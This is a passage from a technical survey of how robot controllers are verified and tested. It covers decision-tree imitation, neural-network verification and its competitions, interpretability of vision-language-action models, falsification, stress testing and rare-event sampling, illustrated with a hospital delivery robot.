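Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle has to stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their tree had 31 nodes and, like the network it imitated, played perfectly. To prove that it never loses, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle wobbles and misses it.

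The researchers used the counterexample to find the region where the tree chose a bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree to override that action. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The original network didn't have this flaw, so the imitation had introduced it. Nobody knows whether the network had other flaws. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't cover the network, so engineers who want the guarantee have to install the tree in the robot.

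Bastani and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps, with simplified physics |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input errors don't change the action, at five sampled states |
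| Make a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No proof reported |

The cheetah tree lost only 4% of the network's score, but nobody could keep its 9,757 nodes in mind. A tree can therefore be verifiable without being readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree. Some of the size may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER doesn't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents at once, which brings back the problem of interactions.

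These trees also need inputs that people can understand. The Atari tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen. A tree for the hospital robot could start with "is the nearest person closer than 2.25 m?", but other software would have to find the person first, and that software might well be a neural network.

### People checking rules for a robot team

Many researchers call formal rules "interpretable" without testing whether people interpret them correctly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested its rules on anyone but its own authors. It also reports an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

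The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the specification or some permitted plan would let blue lose. Any opposing players stood still. Each participant judged 30 cases, with the specification shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

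On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Most of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which participants accepted a specification that allowed blue to lose. They judged these specifications wrongly more often than rightly, though they tended to recognise valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. Someone who read the hospital robot's tree this way would see that it stops for an approaching visitor and approve it without considering the visitor who faints.

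Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve participants' accuracy, although they preferred the text. The decision trees didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The experiment doesn't measure the error rate of real safety reviews, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that it does. The game was new to all the participants, who earned $0.67 for a correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. They also had no tools and no colleagues to check their work. On the other hand, the specifications had at most 49 symbols, which is short compared with the rules for almost any mobile robot. The participants judged specifications rather than controllers, so the evidence about behaviour trees is indirect.

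People did better in an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues reanalysed. Its participants, who all had some training in temporal logic, judged whether *one given run* satisfied a formula. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but following one run is plainly easier than ruling out every bad one. This suggests having software search for a bad run and a person work out what went wrong, which is how Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing people example runs alongside the rules, and training them to look for violations as auditors do.

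### Legible and predictable motion

Visitors to the hospital will never see the controller, so they have to predict the robot from the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that matter here. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer expects when they already know the robot's goal. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it. The paper's mathematical models assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently.

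Suppose the hospital robot is crossing a lobby towards two doors 10 m ahead, one 1 m to its left and the other 1 m to its right, and its goal is the left door. The efficient path is a straight line, which is what people who know the goal would expect. But after 3 m on that path, the robot is only 30 cm left of centre. A robot going to the right door would add just 8 cm to its journey by starting this way, so an onlooker can't tell much. If the robot instead moves a full metre to the left in those first 3 m and then drives straight ahead, the left door becomes a much better guess, because starting that way would add 39 cm to a journey to the right door. This legible path is 11 cm longer than the efficient one, and it would look slightly odd to someone who already knew the goal.

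The models thus imply that legibility and predictability can conflict, and experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed this. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes software that exaggerates a robot's movements to convey its goal, but limits how far they depart from the expected path. Novice users inferred the goal better when the motion stayed within the limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the robot's goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also reports a test of such motion in a task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that it improved their performance and made people trust the robot more.

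Legible motion could prevent some of the delivery robot's collisions, because people who can tell where it is going can keep out of its way. But if the robot's laser has frozen, it can curve towards the left door, making its destination clear, and still hit someone standing there.

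## Proof and inspection of neural-network controllers

A reader can find the line in the hospital robot's behaviour tree that makes it brake for people, but a neural network has no such line. The network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes one number on. Training sets all the weights together, so the robot's braking may depend on millions of them, and the same weights may also affect how it steers around a trolley.

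In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) identified internal signals in vision-language-action models that tracked a concept, such as an object or a type of movement, and switched them off one at a time. This made no difference in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task, which suggests that the models store the same concept in several places.

A neural network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it, but they need a precise requirement. "Brake if a person is closer than 2.25 m" is precise when the input is the distance to the nearest person, but not when the input is a camera image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Nobody can write a formula that picks out the images with a person within 2.25 m, who might be in a wheelchair or half hidden by a curtain, so engineers use networks to detect people.

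Researchers therefore prove narrower statements. A proof of *local robustness* shows, for example, that the network still detects the person in a particular photograph when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%. The proof covers only that photograph and those changes. With a *perception contract*, engineers assume a limit on the vision software's error, prove that the rest of the controller is safe within that limit, and test the assumption separately. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, list such contracts among several ways to replace the camera with a simpler model, and warn that the model may not match the real system.

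### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Suppose a tiny network sets the hospital robot's speed $v$ from the gap $g$, in metres, to a parked trolley ahead. Its two neurons are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output zero if their sum is negative and otherwise leave it unchanged:

$$v = \max(0,\ g-1) - \max(0,\ g-2)$$

The robot stands still at 1 m or closer, drives at 1 m/s from 2 m outwards, and in between drives at $g-1$.

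The simplest way to verify a network is to pass a whole range of inputs through it at once. For gaps from 1.5 to 3 m, neuron 1 outputs between 0.5 and 2, and neuron 2 between 0 and 1. The speed is the first output minus the second, so it must lie between 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 = 2 m/s. These bounds are correct but very loose, since the robot never reverses or exceeds 1 m/s. The lower bound combines neuron 1's output at 1.5 m with neuron 2's output at 3 m, and the gap can't be both. In a deeper network, each layer starts from the previous layer's loose ranges, so the error usually grows.

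Splitting the range into smaller cases tightens the bounds:

| Gap (m) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Calculated speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |

Cutting the range into 150 slices of 1 cm would leave an error of at most 0.01 m/s. But a network with five inputs, each cut into 150 slices, would need 76 billion cases.

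Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off is often better. Beyond 2 m both neurons are on, so the speed is $(g-1)-(g-2)$, which is exactly 1. Two neurons have at most four on/off combinations, but 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Practical tools therefore try to avoid most splits.

They can do this by enclosing a neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For gaps from 1.5 to 3 m, neuron 2's output is at least $g-2$ and at most $\tfrac{2}{3}(g-1.5)$. Subtracting these lines from neuron 1's output, $g-1$, shows that the speed is at most 1 and at least $g/3$, which is never below 0.5. This gives the exact range, 0.5 to 1, without splitting. For larger networks, the bounds are rarely exact. The tool α,β-CROWN calculates linear bounds on graphics processors, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits cases where they are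 still too loose.

### From ACAS Xu to the competitions

The best-known early success was the verification of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had compressed a large table of advice into 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of these networks with Reluplex, a tool that splits a neuron into on and off cases only when it has to. For example, they verified that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft within a given range of distances is directly ahead and approaching.

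The networks' small size and their inputs both made the proof easier. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, so the researchers could write the requirement in terms of the numbers that the network receives, which they couldn't have done with a camera image.

ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verification tools. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the time limits for all the questions in one benchmark could total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. The tools ran on rented cloud machines,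 most with a single graphics processor.

The 2026 benchmarks also included VGGNet-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets). A typical question about an image classifier concerns small changes to one image. Tools can sometimes answer such a question for a large network because few neurons switch on or off within that small range. The claim that a robot's network detects every patient in a corridor is far larger than the claim that a classifier's answer is stable around one photograph, even if the two networks are similar in size.

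The competition's scoring is a reason for some caution about the proofs. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a faulty proof can go undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Another problem is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a robot's computer rounds after each operation. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. They tightened the rules in 2026 but say that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network. Engineers can allow for this by proving a stricter limit than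 they need, such as 0.99 m/s for a robot that must stay below 1 m/s.

### Following the network around the loop

*Closed-loop verification* calculates where the robot could end up after a series of commands, which a bound on one command doesn't show. Software calculates bounds on the network's output and feeds them into the equations of motion to get a range of next states. It then runs the network on that range and repeats the process for every control cycle.

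Suppose the hospital robot starts 1.4 to 1.6 m from the trolley, uses the two-neuron network, and reaches each commanded speed at once. The network commands between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s, so the robot covers 4 to 6 cm in 0.1 s. The simple calculation subtracts 6 cm from the smallest gap and 4 cm from the largest, which gives a new range of 1.34 to 1.56 m. But the robot drives at 0.4 m/s when it is 1.4 m away and at 0.6 m/s when it is 1.6 m away, so the actual range is 1.36 to 1.54 m.

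The difference is only 2 cm at each end, but it builds up. At first, the actual range shrinks by 10% in each cycle while the calculated range grows by 10%. After 3.2 seconds, the calculated range includes a gap of zero, so the software can't rule out a collision, even though the robot never gets closer than 1 m.

The remedy is to keep track of how the speed depends on the gap $g$. Here the next gap is exactly $0.9g + 0.1$, so a calculation that uses this formula has no excess error. With thousands of neurons and a robot that turns, the relationship is no longer a straight line. Software has to approximate it, which adds some error in every cycle, and ten seconds of driving takes 100 cycles.

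*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a separate category at the annual ARCH-COMP competition for systems in which a neural network controls a physical process described by equations. These networks can be tiny. The network in one long-running example, a cruise control, has five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, a third of the size of one ACAS Xu network.

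### Learned certificates

Another method is to look for a *certificate*, a function $C$ of the state for which the states with $C \le 0$ form a forward-invariant set that contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe one. Engineers then don't need to follow the robot through time. For the robot and the trolley, $C = 1 - g$ works. It is negative at every starting gap from 1.4 to 1.6 m, and it is 1 at contact. When the gap is at least 1 m, the robot's speed never exceeds $g-1$, so in one cycle it covers at most a tenth of the distance beyond 1 m. The gap therefore never falls below 1 m. This argument holds for all time, whereas the simple step-by-step calculation failed after 3.2 seconds.

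For a robot with a dozen state variables, nobody may be able to guess a suitable $C$. Researchers can instead train a second network to act as the certificate. They sample many states, penalise the network wherever it breaks one of the conditions, and continue until it meets them all at every sample. A verifier must then check the conditions for all states, because passing at even a million samples doesn't prove that they hold everywhere. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data and retrain the network.

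The hardest condition to check is that the robot stays in the set from one cycle to the next, because the check involves the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate network. The verifier has to analyze two networks instead of one, although only for a single cycle. If training never produces a valid certificate, the controller may be unsafe, or the certificate network may be too small or badly trained. Retraining the controller means checking the certificate again.

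### A camera that steers an aircraft

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a related kind of function to find where a controller fails, rather than to prove it safe. The controller steers a simulated Cessna along a runway at 5 m/s. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The controller fails if the aircraft leaves the runway.

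The researchers used a flight simulator to generate the camera image for each of about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover, and recorded the controller's command for each image. They then trained another network to estimate how close the aircraft would come to leaving the runway in the next 10 seconds. They counted a starting state as a failure if this estimate was zero or negative, and could then examine the images along the aircraft's path.

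The method defines the requirement in terms of the aircraft's position, so nobody has to specify what a runway looks like in pixels. A simulator provides the image for each position. The search covers three numbers for position and heading plus a few conditions, instead of every possible image. The analysis took about 15 hours, mostly spent generating images and running the controller on them. The researchers estimate that simulating a million full trajectories would have taken about 70 days.

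The controller sometimes failed in good light. From one starting state, it steered the aircraft off the runway in the morning because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. At night, the marking was too dim to cause this error, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. From another state, the aircraft left the runway only at night, when the network couldn't detect the centreline. Cloud made little difference, probably because the controller averages and shrinks each image before using it. An analyst might well think to test at night, but would be less likely to suspect a clearly lit marking.

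Testing the vision network alone would have given misleading results. From some states, the aircraft stayed on the runway even though the network's estimates were badly wrong, while from others a small error was enough to make the aircraft leave the runway.

The researchers then added failure images, labelled with the correct positions, to the original training data and trained the vision network further. The estimated failure region shrank by 20%. On a different runway, the network's average error fell by 10%. But the aircraft now failed from some states where it had succeeded before. It also still left the different runway in some runs because of features missing from the added images, such as another runway merging from the right.

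The 20% figure comes from a trained approximation based on simulated images. It is good evidence that retraining helped in the simulator, but it doesn't prove that states outside the failure region are safe. The evidence for the failures is stronger, because the researchers could run the aircraft from a suspect state and watch it leave the runway.

### The gap in scale

Vision-language-action models are far larger than the networks in closed-loop proofs. *DiMaS* (2026) describes π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, as a 3-billion-parameter vision-language network joined to a 300-million-parameter "action expert" that generates movements. The table compares π0.5 with other networks, using figures from Grant and colleagues for SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. The ACAS Xu figure follows from the network's layout.

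| Network | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (one of 45) | Advises an aircraft which way to turn | about 13,000 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifies images | about 138 million |
| SmolVLA | Controls robot arms | 450 million |
| π0.5 | Controls robot arms | about 3.3 billion |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Controls robot arms | 7 billion |

π0.5 has about 250,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The verification time need not grow in proportion. It could grow much faster, since the number of on/off combinations doubles with every neuron, or more slowly if a narrow question leaves most neurons fixed.

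π0.5 and SmolVLA are also hard to verify because they start from random numbers and refine them into a movement in ten steps. A verifier would have to carry its bounds through the action expert ten times to cover one short burst of movement, and then through the physics of the arm and whatever it touches. Both models also accept instructions in ordinary language, so the verifier would have to cover every sentence a user might say.

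### Inspecting the internals of robot models

When researchers cannot prove a property of the whole model, they can still try to find out what its internal numbers represent. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) did this for π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that learns to express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. For one layer of π0.5, the team expressed 2,048 numbers using at most 100 features at a time. They then compared when each feature was active with the robot's camera images.

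Of 120 randomly chosen features, 95 had a recognisable meaning, but that meaning was often just a particular training scene. In one layer of a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, a classifier labelled only 32 of 2,044 features as general and the rest as tied to particular scenes or demonstrations. Training on DROID, a more varied collection of real robot recordings, raised the number of general features to 104 of 2,046. These counts are rough because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled examples per dataset.

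Engineers might learn from such a result that a robot has memorised its training scenes and may fail in a new kitchen. But they can't use it to predict which kitchens the robot will fail in, or what it will do there.

Researchers can also *steer* a model by strengthening a feature while the robot works. In simulation, strengthening a feature normally active just before a grasp made the arm hover above the object without picking it up. Strengthening another feature, normally active while the robot carried something, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run it pushed a basket out of the way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports similar control over properties such as speed, including on a physical arm.

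These experiments show that some features affect the robot's movements. But Swann and colleagues found that many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. This is a serious limitation for safety analysis, because an engineer who turned up a "move slowly" feature near patients would still have to test whether the robot slowed down and whether anything else changed.

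Grant and colleagues intervened more drastically by recording a model's internal activations during one task, then inserting them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. SmolVLA did so 52.1% of the time. In 50 trials with a physical arm, the researchers moved the target object 10–15 cm before inserting the recording, and the arm went to the object's old position every time.

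Grant and colleagues conclude that the models store movements as fixed coordinates, and that this explains why moving an object a few centimetres can make a robot fail. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than a reader might infer from the percentages. In π0.5 they replaced the output of the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, which is close to replaying the recorded commands. Without the replacement, the physical arm went to the object's new position. Behavioural tests provide more direct evidence of the weakness. Grant and colleagues cite one in which slightly moving the objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 38% at best.

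Another of their experiments shows why reading a model's internals may not predict its behaviour. They told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the model's later layers with over 99% accuracy. The model contained information about the instruction, but that information had little influence on the robot's movement, so an analyst who found it might wrongly expect the robot to obey.

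So far, this research has been more successful at changing behaviour than at predicting it. In a convincing test of prediction, analysts would examine a model's internals, write down which new scenes it will fail in, and then run the robot. Their predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of a colleague who had only watched the robot's earlier trials. Neither Swann and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues made that comparison in their experiments.

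### Whether proof will reach large models

Progress in verification gives reason for optimism. Early methods handled networks with 300 neurons, and current ones can check selected properties of networks with millions of parameters. α,β-CROWN can handle transformers, the type of network that vision-language-action models are built on. Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, and can redesign a controller when a proof fails. Manganaris and colleagues consider formal methods a promising way to make learned robot controllers transparent and reliable enough for real use.

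The main reason for doubt comes from the same survey, which argues that the complexity that made learned controllers useful seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. Faster computers would help with the size of the networks, but even a verifier with unlimited speed would need a definition of "person" in pixels and a complete model of a hospital to prove that a camera-controlled robot never hits anyone there.

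A proof covering everything from the camera image to safe movement therefore seems unlikely for models like π0.5 without a new way to state the requirement. Proofs about a small part of the robot are much more realistic. As with ModelPlex, the hospital could let a large model interpret staff instructions and choose the route while a verified monitor rejects unsafe speeds. The proof would not cover whether the robot takes the medicine to the right ward.

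## Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers who can't prove anything useful about a controller can still test it in a simulator and look for a run that violates the requirement. They don't need to know how the controller works internally, so the same search works on both a behaviour tree and a model with billions of parameters.

Drawing scenarios at random, each as often as it occurs in real corridors, seldom finds rare failures, though it is the obvious way to search. If the hospital robot breaks its requirement once in a million deliveries, 100,000 simulated deliveries have a 90% chance of containing no failure.

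A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario. Suppose a failure requires three independent coincidences, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Random runs produce all three about once in a million runs. But if the results show when one coincidence is in place, the search can keep it and look for the next, and needs only about 300 runs on average. Getting that information from a run that didn't fail is difficult.

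### Falsification

In *falsification*, engineers give each run a score for how close it came to breaking the requirement. An optimisation program then changes the scenario to lower the score. The hospital robot must never be moving when it touches a person, so a suitable score is:

- the smallest gap between the robot and a person while the robot was moving, in metres, if they didn't touch
- minus the robot's speed at contact, in metres per second, if they did.

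A negative score means a failure, and a faster collision scores lower than a slow one.

Suppose a patient behind a parked trolley steps into the robot's path and stands still. The robot is driving at 1 m/s and brakes for anyone closer than 2.25 m, but its engineers haven't yet added the rule that slows it down beside trolleys. The search can vary only how far away the robot is when the patient steps out.

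| Run | Robot's distance when the patient steps out | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | The robot brakes at 2.25 m and stops 1.65 m away | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.5 m | The robot brakes at once and stops 0.9 m away | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 m | The robot hits the patient at 0.45 m/s | −0.45 |

The scores from the first two runs show that a shorter distance is worse, so the optimiser tries a still shorter one and finds a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would have given both runs the same result.

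The score doesn't help when the patient steps out more than 2.25 m from the robot, because the robot always stops 1.65 m away and all those runs score the same. The optimiser can then only choose at random. In a corridor 60 m long, a random choice lands in the last 2.25 m about 4% of the time, and in the last 0.6 m, where the robot can't stop, 1% of the time, so the score makes the range that the optimiser has to hit by chance about four times as wide. This advantage multiplies when several conditions have to be right at once.

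### Scores for rules about time

Some requirements concern a sequence of events, which a single distance can't capture. *Signal temporal logic* adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic, and comes with a recipe for the score. "Always" takes the smallest margin during the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. For the rule "the speed always stays below 90 km/h", the score is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(90 - \text{speed}_t)$$

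so a car that reaches 102 km/h at any moment scores −12. For "after coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, get clear of it within 50 time steps", a robot that spends 50 steps no more than 0.3 m away scores −0.2.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to check a robot whose software the examiner can't inspect. A "regulator" writes the rules, scores recorded runs and reports which rules need work, and a "designer" then retrains the policy. Both are roles in the researchers' procedure, and no real authority took part. The researchers tried it on a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart and on one that steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The table compares the policies before and after retraining.

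| Rule | Runs that satisfied it, before → after | Worst score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: don't accelerate until a sharp turn is over | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
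| Robot: don't linger near an obstacle | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

These figures give an average gain of 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because they count the gain on sharp turns as 53 points when their own results give 27.

The worst scores improved much less than the averages, though they would matter more to a safety analyst. After retraining, the game policy still reached 100 km/h, and in the one run in a hundred where it stayed off the track too long, it broke the rule as badly as before.

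ROVER scores the runs it receives and doesn't look for new scenarios. All the Mario Kart runs used the same track and conditions, and varied only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The researchers leave coverage and rare events to other methods. Engineers could, however, use the same scores in a falsification program, which would search for scenarios that lower them.

### Adaptive stress testing and factory workers

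*Adaptive stress testing* builds a scenario one step at a time. At each step, a learning algorithm chooses what the surroundings do next, such as where the patient puts their foot, and it learns from many runs which choices lead to failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 2015. In its usual form, the algorithm tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(w_t) - \text{penalty}$$

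Here $p(w_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$. The penalty applies only if the run ends without a failure, and it grows with the distance from a failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the more likely of two failures scores higher. For example, a patient stepping out from behind a trolley would score higher than a visitor sprinting, spinning round and falling over.

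Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, adapted the method to a simulated factory cell. A laser scanner and a light curtain stop the robot when somebody enters, and fences close off the rest. The researchers planted three flaws, one at a time, and let the algorithm control a virtual worker. The worker could combine walking and leaning in 30 ways and made eight such movements per run, which gives $30^8$, or about 656 billion, possible sequences.

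They rewarded the algorithm for bringing the worker near a fast-moving robot, and dropped the preference for likely behaviour because they wanted to find even improbable hazards. Each search had 200 runs. The table shows how many searches out of ten found the flaw with random choice and with each of two versions of the guided search.

| Planted flaw | Random | Guided, version 1 | Guided, version 2 |
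|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner covers too narrow a zone | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot's elbow sticks out into the maintenance bay | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Part of the fence is missing | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The guided searches needed about half as many runs on average. This is a clear improvement, but the researchers designed the three flaws themselves and chose the worker's starting point to suit each one.

In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) looked for mistakes that would endanger someone working with a robot arm and a mobile robot. Each of the six steps in the worker's routine is one of four actions: walking to the other station, picking up a part, waiting or putting the part down. That allows $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences. The researchers discarded the impossible ones, such as those that put down a part before picking it up,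 which left 266.

Their search first simulated sequences at normal walking speed, starting with those closest to the correct routine. It then took the riskiest and adjusted the worker's speed and the position of the part to make them worse. Its risk score works the other way round from a falsification score, so higher is worse:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot is slow} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is fast and } d \text{ metres away} \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if it is fast and touches the worker with force } F \end{cases}$$

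"Slow" typically means below 0.25 m/s, and $F_{\max}$ is the force limit for the body part the robot hits. A fast robot a metre away scores 0.37. The researchers counted any sequence that could score above 1.7 as hazardous, meaning a collision force above 70% of $F_{\max}$.

With 500 runs, the guided search found 34 hazardous sequences on average and random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, the figures were 16.9 and 17.2, so guidance did not help. A variant that picked sequences at random in proportion to their risk did worse than plain random search with either number of runs.

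The likely reason is that the search reserved 60% of its runs for the first stage. With 300 runs, that was 180, so it never tried 86 of the 266 possible sequences. With 500 runs, it could try them all and still have 234 runs left for the second stage. The random search also drew only from these 266 sequences, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the step that removed over 90% of the candidates before any simulation began.

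Huck (2024) explains in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* that the more detail a simulation contains, the more scenarios there are and the smaller the share of them a search can cover. He therefore first uses a crude model, small enough to search completely, to find suspicious sequences of events, then checks those sequences in a detailed simulator. This two-level method did better overall than the guided search, although the guided search did better in some cases.

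### From a counterexample to a probability

A counterexample shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Even the most likely failure that adaptive stress testing finds may account for only a small part of the total risk. *Rare-event sampling* estimates the total risk.

One version, *importance sampling*, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that in reality a patient steps out on 1 in 1,000 of the robot's trips past a trolley, and that the floor is wet on 1 in 100 trips. The simulator makes each happen half the time. A trip with both has a real probability of 1 in 100,000 but turns up in a quarter of the simulated runs, so each such run gets a weight of

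$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.00004$$

If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a failure, and all 100 involve both conditions, the estimated probability is $100 \times 0.00004 / 1{,}000$, or four in a million trips. Ordinary random simulation would produce one such failure every 250,000 runs on average.

Another version, *splitting*, uses the falsification score. The engineers start 1,000 random runs and keep the 10% that come closest to a failure. They copy each of these runs from its most dangerous moment, let the copies continue differently by chance, and again keep the closest 10%. If six rounds lead to a failure, the probability of failure is about $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and the calculation takes about 6,000 runs.

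Any error in the assumed probabilities carries over into both versions' estimates. If patients really step out on 1 trip in 200, the estimate of four in a million should be twenty in a million. Importance sampling can also go wrong without any warning. For example, the estimate will be too low if the most common real failure happens on a dry floor, and only under conditions that the altered simulator hardly ever produces.

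### Likely scenarios that show a chosen behaviour

Extreme failures aren't always the most useful thing to look for. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, give the example of a driverless car that swerves wildly for a farm animal at 60 mph. Engineers who plan to use it only in New York City would rather know that it swerves a little for pedestrians. Their method therefore samples scenarios according to both likelihood and behaviour:

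$$p(\text{scenario} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{scenario}) \times p(\text{scenario})$$

Suppose the hospital robot swerves moderately around drip stands, which it meets on 1 delivery in 10, and violently around balloons, which it meets on 1 in 1,000. If the moderate swerve counts as a 20% match for "swerves a lot" and the violent one as a full match, multiplying each match by its frequency gives 0.02 and 0.001. Drip stands then appear in the sample 20 times as often as balloons. The program builds its sample by repeatedly making small changes to a scenario. It always accepts a change that raises the product, and it sometimes accepts one that lowers it so that it doesn't get stuck on a single extreme case.

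Zhou and colleagues applied this approach to three controllers that steer a simulated robot from one corner of an arena to the opposite corner, and asked for scenarios in which the robot drives almost straight. Two controllers, which use explicit rules to plan or calculate a path, passed obstacles on either side about equally. The third, a neural network that had learned from example paths, mostly kept to the left. Nothing in the network's structure favours one side, so the researchers attribute the preference to chance in the examples or the training. The network also drove very close to obstacles because it had copied example paths that cut corners tightly. On a physical robot with imprecise steering, this could cause collisions.

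They also studied a controller for a seven-jointed arm that reaches under a divider on a table. It often failed, so they sampled its most successful runs, and in all of them the target was on the left. The controller steered only the hand around the divider. On the right, other parts of the arm had less room and could get stuck. After they made the controller keep farther from the divider, it succeeded on both sides.

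A success rate would have shown that the arm often failed, but the sample suggested why. However, someone has to think of the behaviour to look for. Measuring how often the navigator arrives, for example, would not reveal that it tends to go left.

### The sim-to-real gap

All of these searches examine a simulated robot, and a controller can behave differently on the physical one. This difference, called the *sim-to-real gap*, comes from errors in how the simulator models physics, sensors, delays and people.

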